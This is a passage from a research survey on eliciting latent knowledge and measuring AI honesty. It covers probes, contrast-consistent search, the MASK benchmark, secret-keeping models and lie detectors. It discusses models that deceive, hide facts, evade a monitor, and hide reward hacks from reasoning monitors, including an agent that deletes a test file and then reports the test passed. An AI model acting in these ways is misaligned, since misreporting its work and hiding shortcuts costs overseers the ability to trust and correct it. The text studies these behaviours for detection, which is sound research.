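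When steering with a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the information the probe detects. The direction may track something that usually accompanies deception, or the model may use the information in a way that adding a constant direction doesn't imitate. The push may also have been the wrong size or at the wrong layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the best layers for steering on high-stakes situations and sycophancy came about ten layers before the best layer for detection.

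### A clean test of knowing against saying

A better experiment would use one model and several hundred facts, and test each fact with two forced-choice tasks. In the saying task, for example, the model answers whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and the measure is the margin between YES and NO. In the using task, the model chooses a flight for someone who wants to visit Australia's parliament, and the measure is the margin between Canberra and Sydney. NO should be the right answer to half the saying questions.

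Before intervening, researchers should make the reporting task and the task that tests another use of the representation equally sensitive to disturbance. Equal scores aren't enough, since one task may be closer to the model's limit. Researchers can add random disturbances of increasing size and adjust the questions until the AUCs for both tasks fall at the same rate.

They then train two interventions on a separate set of facts. Intervention S should disrupt the model's ability to report a fact without disrupting its ability to use it, and intervention U should do the reverse. Both should change the same layer by the same amount, in subspaces of the same size. That should be a middle layer, because an intervention near the end could too easily affect only the answer words. Since the interventions are trained to have selective effects, they may work only on the training questions, so the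 test needs new facts and new wordings. It should also replace YES and NO with other answers, such as "correct" and "incorrect". If S no longer disrupts reporting after this change, it was acting on the words YES and NO rather than on the ability to report.

The table gives invented AUCs for a successful result.

| Condition | Saying | Using |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.93 | 0.93 |
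| Intervention S | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Intervention U | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Saying rises by 0.30 from S to U while using falls by 0.29, so a single process that supports both tasks cannot explain the results. If U had instead lowered saying to 0.58, both would have fallen, and the two tasks might depend on the same resource, with using needing more of it.

Researchers should use at least 20 random directions as a baseline, because the effects of single directions can vary widely. In one of Steele and colleagues' steering tests, three random directions of the same size changed between 2 and 57 per cent of answers. Researchers should also train each intervention several times from different starting points, repeat everything at several strengths, and check that the model can still write coherently and answer unrelated questions. They should measure margins as well as AUCs, because S may change only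 the model's criterion for answering YES.

A crossing would show that the model's ability to state facts is separable from its ability to use them. To test whether the model represents a fact on a particular occasion but doesn't state it, researchers can use facts that the intact model states wrongly but acts on correctly. For example, it might misname a country's capital but book flights to the right city. The researchers can then copy the activity in the S subspace from similar facts that the model states correctly. If this corrects the statement without changing the booking, and copying from unrelated questions changes neither, the fault was in reporting.

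## Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can test whether a model misstates a country's capital because they know the right answer. Getting a true answer is harder when nobody can check it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrated it with the example of a diamond in a vault.

### The diamond and the camera

An AI runs the vault's security system. One part of the AI, a network called the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these actions are too complicated for a person to follow. A series that stops a thief, one that replaces the diamond with a fake, and one that tampers with the camera might all lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal.

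The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that video correctly, so the network should contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on scenes they can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. They would hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they can't judge.

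Training could produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** translates what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The **human simulator** uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

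The two reporters give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss on those scenes. If people misjudge some scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that produce misleading footage on all of them.

### Four scenes in the vault

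The reporters' answers differ when appearances are misleading. Suppose researchers stage four scenes, know where the diamond is in each, and have good reason to think the predictor has modelled each scene correctly. They then ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

| | Camera shows the diamond | Camera shows an empty pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond on the pedestal** | Translator YES, simulator YES | Translator YES, simulator NO |
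| **Diamond gone** | Translator NO, simulator YES | Translator NO, simulator NO |

Ordinary training covers only the two scenes in which the camera is accurate, but the test needs the other two. In one, the diamond has been stolen and a hacked camera shows it in place. In the other, the diamond is safe but a faulty camera shows it missing. From the first scene to the second, the model's knowledge moves towards YES (the diamond is safe), while a viewer's expected belief moves towards NO. If the reporter's probability of answering YES rises, say from 0.1 to 0.9, it can't depend only on the viewer's belief, assuming the reporter never becomes less likely to answer YES when the viewer becomes more confident that the diamond is safe.

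All four scenes are necessary. If the researchers staged only the theft with the hacked camera, a reporter that answered NO to anything unusual would pass. It would fail the scene with the faulty camera, where the correct answer is YES. A reporter that always contradicted the camera would pass both misleading scenes but fail the two ordinary ones. The ordinary scenes also establish which end of the reporter's scale means YES, much as a third condition does in a reversed association.

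A reporter that passed the test would not be simulating a person who sees only the camera, but it might be simulating the researchers, who knew where the diamond was. It would then give wrong answers about any tampering that fooled the researchers too. They can't test for this, because they can't stage tampering that fools them and also know the right answer. The test also wouldn't show that the model believes its answers, or that it would still give them if a false answer served some aim.

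### What training on answers can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this argument. It defines an honest answer as the one most probable given the model's own beliefs. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the models that are fully capable on the training cases over the others. The method may then produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn to predict them, every fully capable model will predict the verdict instead of answering honestly.

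One example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model could learn to predict whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result is narrower than the paper's title. It shows only that training may go wrong. In practice, networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and direct translation may be simpler than simulating a person, so training may favour it. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on the model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that read its activations.

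A model that simulates its evaluator would be harmless if it simulated one that could not be fooled. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge users' answers to one-digit additions and rewarded it partly for agreeing with the user. Each prompt included a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting they had left out of training. It accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The results varied widely because the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs.

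The model also didn't have to generalise very far. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. Whenever accepting it earned less than 1, training already gave the highest reward to the right verdict. A model of the vault would have to generalise much further, to how a perfect evaluator would judge scenes that no evaluator in its training could judge.

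### Searching for truth without labels

If people's answers are the problem, researchers can try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
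2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and do the same for No, so that the probe doesn't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. Call these p(Yes) and p(No).

For each question, the probe's loss is

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [min(p(Yes), p(No))]².

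The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises that. With p(Yes) at 0.9 and p(No) at 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the probe's answer from yes to no. The loss therefore can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy in their evaluations, which requires labels. They also outlined a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

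Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for the models' own answers. Adjusting the thresholds so that the models gave each answer equally often raised their accuracy to 67.2 per cent, so threshold errors account for about half of the difference. A better sign of a real gap came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82 per cent. The prompts didn't mislead most of the other models.

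Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h is always consistent, and one of its two probabilities is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

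The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, but the experiments show that trained probes can find some of them. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. On DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.

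This is the human simulator in the form of a direction in the activations. A representation of someone else's opinions can pass the test, just as it can meet the coherence standard for belief, and adding more rules of logic would not separate the model's view from Alice's. Burns had suggested that a model would contain few enough such features for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

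### Labels that fit together

A newer method asks more of coherence than agreement between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set is

score = α × (sum of log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where each log-probability is for one label given all the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part stops the method from giving every item the same label.

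Models trained on these labels were as good at checking solutions to maths problems and recognising common misconceptions as models trained on correct labels. The more relevant test was picking which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people did this with 60 per cent accuracy, and the method reached 80 per cent. The bloggers had stated their gender, which provided an answer key that the human judges could not have produced. A reporter that simulated those judges would have scored about 60 per cent.

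The method fails when nothing would lead the pretrained model to pick out the intended concept. Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that helps explain both results. Maximising coherence amounts to choosing the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model's prior, so the method depends on that prior. For a model trained on human writing, "what people would say" may have a shorter description than "what is true" on questions where the two differ.

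In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under harder conditions, including CCS and a less compute-intensive relative of Wen and colleagues' method, and found none of them reliable. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their answers on political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as to their answers on maths.

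Another problem is that malicious commands are rare, so most of the examples available for training a detector are safe ones. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, only one method distinguished malicious commands from safe ones with an AUC above 0.75. This method was a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of the commands. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version.

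Proposed fixes have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation in CCS to keep the probe from finding other prominent features instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests, and it did not change their conclusions. Combining many probes helped with some distracting features but not all.

### Models with a known gap

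Researchers can also train a model to give false answers on cue, and test whether a probe still finds the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models, which answered correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Alice therefore accepts 21 + 34 = 55 and rejects 65, while Bob does the opposite. These are the crossed cases of the diamond example, with Bob's rule in place of the viewer's belief.

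Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share = (probe's AUC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's labels with Bob in the prompt. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

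The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to answer. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent after training on all the questions, including Bob's, which is the situation it was meant for.

An alternative is to detect untrustworthy answers without trying to correct them. Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector from Alice's easy questions alone. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. It did worse on tasks where Bob and Alice gave similar answers, which suggests it was not merely detecting the name.

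These results may be too favourable, because the training rewarded correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt. That could have strengthened the signal that the probes later found.

### Secrets and censored topics

Later studies trained models to hide a fact instead of giving wrong answers. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* used this design and added two models. One follows a coded instruction and refuses to reveal it. The other gives advice suited to the user's gender but denies knowing it. This second model answered questions that depend on gender about as well as the original model did when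 told the gender outright, so it represents and uses the user's gender.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secrets. When the auditor asked about them directly, the best technique was to write the start of the model's reply, which revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. Readings from the activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without activating the secret. Neither approach did much to reveal the secret word. The same readings from the original models, taken as a control, helped the auditor only with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

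In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret word into the model using data that contained little else. This left traces in the activations that made internal methods look unrealistically good, so the researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A planted secret can be easier to read than one that a model acquires during ordinary training.

Some gaps arise without researchers planting them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models, which often give false answers on topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26 per cent of the facts. After it was trained to be honest about unrelated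 subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. This training contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them.

Whether the models could report their own errors depended on how the researchers asked. When shown their own answers as if another model had written them, both models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But when asked directly whether its last answer contained errors, the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

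Training on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, so some of the improvement may come from weakening the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. No method removed every falsehood. The results show that the models have learned the facts, but not which account they believe. A model that has learned the official version of an event and others could give any of them, depending on whom it thinks it is speaking for.

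### From facts people can check to facts they can't

Many of the methods in these experiments work without access to the answers they are tested on, as they would have to in the hard case. A probe trained on easy questions works the same way whether or not anyone has the answers to the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues' probes carried over from easy to hard questions and from true to false answers at the same time, and Wen and colleagues' method did better than human judges. The hard questions may not be so different in kind, either. Christiano and colleagues note that whether someone has tampered with a camera is a straightforward fact, and people understand what it means even when they can't find out whether it happened.

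The main reason for doubt is that almost every test question has an answer that somebody knows, so a probe that tracked well-informed opinion would score as well as one that tracked truth. The blog posts are one of the few tests that separate the two. They rule out the possibility that the probe tracks a simulation of those five judges, but it could still track a simulation of a better judge.

Researchers also use answer keys to set up their methods, because they need labels to choose the sign of a CCS probe and often the layer and the wording of the prompt. On questions without known answers, they would have to reuse choices made on other questions and hope that they still worked. Even the figure of 73 per cent depends on a list of facts from an uncensored model. Without such a list, an investigator couldn't tell whether a model that stopped producing new facts was hiding the rest or knew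 no more. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice could fail in this way without anyone realising.

A model's concepts may not match people's, although Friedl and colleagues assume that both describe the world with the same variables. The direct translator has nothing to translate if the model has no internal state that corresponds to the question.

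We therefore learn more from a method's failures on checkable facts than from its successes. If a method follows Alice's opinion of a film review, it can't be trusted on questions where nobody would notice the mistake. Any good method should recover the truth about arithmetic, but a human simulator might too.

Better evidence could come from questions that nobody can answer yet. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. Researchers could record a model's elicited answers and experts' predictions before a measurement, then score the cases where the two differ. If the elicited answers were usually right in those cases, the method could not just be repeating expert opinion. But the test works only for questions that someone eventually answers, and people might never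 discover successful tampering with a camera.

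## Measuring honesty rather than accuracy

Eliciting latent knowledge aims to get true answers from a model. An honesty evaluation has the narrower aim of finding out whether a model asserts what it believes. Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy, which is whether the model's beliefs are true, and a model can have either one without the other.

| The model believes the capital is | It says the capital is | Accurate? | Honest? |
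|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A test that only compares answers with the facts gives full marks to the first and last rows and none to the middle two. It passes a model that contradicted its belief and happened to be right, and fails one that stated its belief and was wrong. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers often present such tests as measures of honesty. A larger model can score higher on them just by learning more facts, even if it is just as likely to contradict its beliefs.

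### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The evaluation then has four parts:

1. **Neutral question.** The model answers a plain question about the proposition three times. For yes/no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
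2. **Pressured question.** The model responds to a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false.
3. **Extraction.** A second language model reads each reply and records which version of the proposition it commits to. Phrases such as "some people say" count as no commitment.
4. **Comparison.** A program checks the pressured statement against the neutral answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the example goes down as "no belief" and can't count as a lie.

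The main result is

P(lie) = (examples where a clear statement contradicts a consistent belief) ÷ (all examples),

and the honesty score is 1 − P(lie). Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie includes the intent to mislead, but the program checks only for the contradiction. They tried to build the intent into the prompts, and don't test for it in the replies.

Unlike the other five types of example, "situation-provided facts" has no neutral questions, because the prompt states what is true. The evaluation assumes that the model believes the prompt.

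### The 2025 results

These percentages are for four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested in March 2025. "Neither" covers the remaining cases, in which the model was evasive, refused, or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
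| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the best honesty score of any model in the study, at 86.9 per cent, mainly because it rarely had a consistent belief and also made a clear statement. When it did both, it contradicted the belief 49 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82 per cent for Grok 2. A low P(lie) is therefore hard to interpret without the "neither" column.

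The same problem affects the study's best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples on which a model had no belief, and also when they used a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. It vanished when they made both changes. So the results support the claim that scale had not made models more honest, but they are weaker evidence that it had made them less honest.

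Across the ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1 per cent of examples. If every example had carried the same 26.6 per cent chance of a lie on each attempt, the figure would have been about 95 per cent. The lies therefore came from a minority of prompts, some of which evidently produce them repeatedly.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and their percentages don't apply to current models. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, lists later scores. Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, covers hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users under separate headings, the distinction Ren and colleagues wanted developers to draw.

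### One contradiction, four explanations

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer under pressure to lie. Because both are outputs, the comparison tests honesty only if the neutral answer reveals what the model believes. If it doesn't, MASK can count an honest answer as a lie or miss a lie.

A model may misreport its belief even without pressure. The censored Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues studied gave false answers to plain questions about Tiananmen Square, although they had learned the facts. If such a model repeated the falsehood under pressure, its two answers would match, and MASK would count the falsehood as an honest mistake. Asking three times would not help if the model had learned to give the same false answer every time.

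The opposite error is to count a contradiction as a lie when it isn't one. Suppose a model consistently answers YES when asked neutrally whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A prompt then tells it to play a government press officer, and it answers NO when a journalist asks the same question. MASK would count this as a lie, but there are at least three other explanations.

The long prompt may have moved the model's threshold for answering YES. Suppose its neutral margin between YES and NO is +2 for "Was it above 5 per cent?" and −2 for "Was it 5 per cent or below?", and the prompt lowers both margins by 3. The margins become −1 and −5, so the model answers NO to both questions. This kind of error is most likely when a prompt demands a one-word answer. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, for example if the model took the press office's briefing as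 better information. Or the model may be writing dialogue for a fictional press officer, in which case there is no real journalist to mislead.

Researchers could try to tell these apart by reversing the question and by setting a task that depends on the figure, such as a confidential estimate of how many people need food aid.

| Explanation | "Above 5 per cent?" | "5 per cent or below?" | Rate used in the estimate |
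|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | NO | YES | About 11 per cent |
| Shifted threshold | NO | NO | About 11 per cent |
| Changed belief | NO | YES | Below 5 per cent |
| Role-play | NO | YES | Either, depending on whether the estimate is part of the story |

The two extra questions identify a shifted threshold and can reveal a changed belief, but neither they nor a confession can reliably separate a lie from role-play. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its persona. Its reports of having lied agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 67 per cent if it had confessed every time. But a model that had only been playing a role would also say, once out of its persona, that its earlier statements were false.

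### Why good examples of deception are scarce

A total such as P(lie) may remain usable despite some wrong labels, but testing a lie detector requires individual examples that are certainly deceptive or certainly honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. Developers can often measure and train away simpler faults such as flattery, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement.

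Much deceptive behaviour needs no strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, however, acts on a view of what the opponent will think. One can test whether the dog is doing the same by watching how it behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical.

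Smith and colleagues apply this to a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries alone don't show which explanation is correct.

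Their second difficulty is role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks, after a security incident, whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, contradicting the facts in the prompt, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but one judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking may have prompted the suspicion, so this doesn't show what a model represents when nobody asks. Still, Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with suppressed words suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

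A prompt can also change what a model believes instead of giving it a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make it say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and after MASK prompts, simply asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify as Gemini again. They infer that the flat statement changed what the model believed about itself, but it might instead have worked as a firmer instruction to stay in character. Either way, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini says something else in other contexts would probably be wrong.

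These arguments show that a contradiction between two contexts isn't enough to label a model deceptive, though models may still deceive strategically. MASK avoids some of these problems by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that present new evidence, but the secret service example still got through.

### Testing the workarounds

Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes is false, regardless of intent. Such statements are much easier to produce, and Smith and colleagues reason that a detector for them would also catch strategic deception, which relies on knowingly false claims. This reasoning doesn't cover deception by omission. Researchers would also still need to know what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false.

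Researchers can also plant a belief by training a model on documents that presuppose an invented fact, then give the model a reason to deny that fact. They still have to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues cite research in which it sometimes failed, especially for implausible facts. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can't check for it by asking. The method therefore works best for beliefs that show in the model's other behaviour, such as the belief about the user's gender in one of Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models.

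Agents offer more evidence because their actions can be compared with what they say. If an agent deletes a test file and then reports that the test passed, its action conflicts with its report. Smith and colleagues agree that this helps, but warn that natural settings have more alternative explanations for such conflicts, including a habit learned in training. A detector built on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm that without examples of strategic lies.

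The most direct evidence of intent is a model's own written reasoning. If a model writes that it will tell the user the backup succeeded so that the user won't investigate, few people would dispute labeling the statement deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for the models of 2025, which needed to write out complicated plans. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its intent, and a detector tested against these labels may only be detecting words about deceiving. The labels also become less reliable if training changes what a model writes without changing what it does.

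### Training that acted on the reasoning

Google analysed a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results concern reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

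Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26 per cent rise applies to their number, there would be 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. A single tendency to hack that increases both measures can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Something else must have changed, most likely how readily the model writes about its shortcuts.

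These figures don't show whether the model still represents a solution as a shortcut when it doesn't mention that it is one. If it does, the omission is unsaid content. But the shortcut may instead have become a habit through practice, like the loan model's harsher wording, so that the model no longer represents it as a shortcut. The written reasoning would look the same in both cases.

### What an internal measure adds

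Researchers could train a probe on a model's activations from solutions where it openly identifies a shortcut, then apply the probe to solutions where it takes a shortcut without mentioning it. If the probe still responded, and steering along its direction made the model abandon the shortcut, that would be evidence that the model represented what it was doing. The probe would have to respond to the shortcut itself rather than to plans to write about it.

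In the press officer example, a truth probe trained on neutral prompts could test whether the model's belief had changed. If the probe still marked "the rate was above 5 per cent" as true while the model answered the journalist, the model's belief probably hadn't changed. If it marked the statement as false, the model may have been sincere. This test assumes that the probe works the same way under both prompts, but Poulis and colleagues found that instructions can change a truth direction.

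The probe would not distinguish a liar from an actor, because both know the real figure. Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Biologists can infer what an animal believes from what it does because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and a probe can at best identify the beliefs.

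Testing whether a model aims to mislead requires changing the situation. If a journalist already has the official statistics, a denial can no longer mislead, so a model acting as a press officer should change its approach if it aims to mislead. A model following a habit or a script would probably continue with the denial. The test needs many variations, because a model could also have learned to respond to cues of scepticism.

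Deception may also have no single internal sign. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without any component that represents them, because its general search for good moves finds them. Smith and colleagues think deception in a model could arise in a similar way, though they don't consider this exact form especially likely. If it did, a detector would have no consistent signal to pick up, even if it scored well on simpler lies.

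Ren and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models to shift their activations towards those produced by prompts asking for honesty. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points in the 7B model and 13.1 in the 13B model. Instructing the models to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Because the score counts every response that isn't a lie as a success, either method could have raised it by making the models more evasive rather than more honest.

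### What to report separately

MASK's honesty score combines failures that need different remedies. A comment under the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* explains that the evaluation marks lies of omission as evasion, along with harmless refusals. MASK also doesn't count an invented claim as a lie if the model has no consistent belief on the subject. Suppose a model writes in a grant proposal that 37 per cent of patients recovered, but when asked neutrally it answers 20, then 45, then 31 per cent. MASK would not count the invented figure as a lie, even though it misinforms the people who read the proposal.

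An evaluation should therefore report at least the following rates, each with its own denominator.

| Finding | What to count | Out of | How MASK records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaid content | Relevant facts that the model represents but leaves out | Relevant facts that it represents | Evasion |
| Contradicted content | Clear statements that conflict with what the model represents | Clear statements on matters that it represents | Lie |
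| Unsupported statements | Statements with no matching internal state | All statements checked | Usually no belief |

To count unsaid content and unsupported statements, evaluators need an internal measure, or at least behaviour that depends on the fact in question, because a neutral answer can't show everything a model represents. For contradicted content, they should also report how many cases remain after testing for a shifted threshold, a changed belief and role-play, because only the remaining cases could be lies.

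Separate rates would also show when training replaces one fault with another. If a model stopped denying 100 facts and began omitting them, its MASK score would improve, but its users would still not learn them.

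## Lie detectors and the evidence they need

Unlike MASK, which compares answers from different prompts, a lie detector scores how likely it is that the model has just lied in a single conversation. Most studies of these detectors define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it aims to mislead. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, points out that this definition includes statements that would mislead nobody. It cites a reply from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then places the city in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench labels the reply a lie.

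### What four detectors read

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the best-known activation probe in 2025, and later papers call it the Apollo probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it using statements of fact, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Each statement stopped five words before its end, and the probe learned to identify which instruction came before it from the activations at the last five tokens. This training doesn't require the model to have said anything false. The probe therefore targets the effect of an instruction to deceive, which is a correlate of lying, and it detects contradicted content only when that effect is also present.

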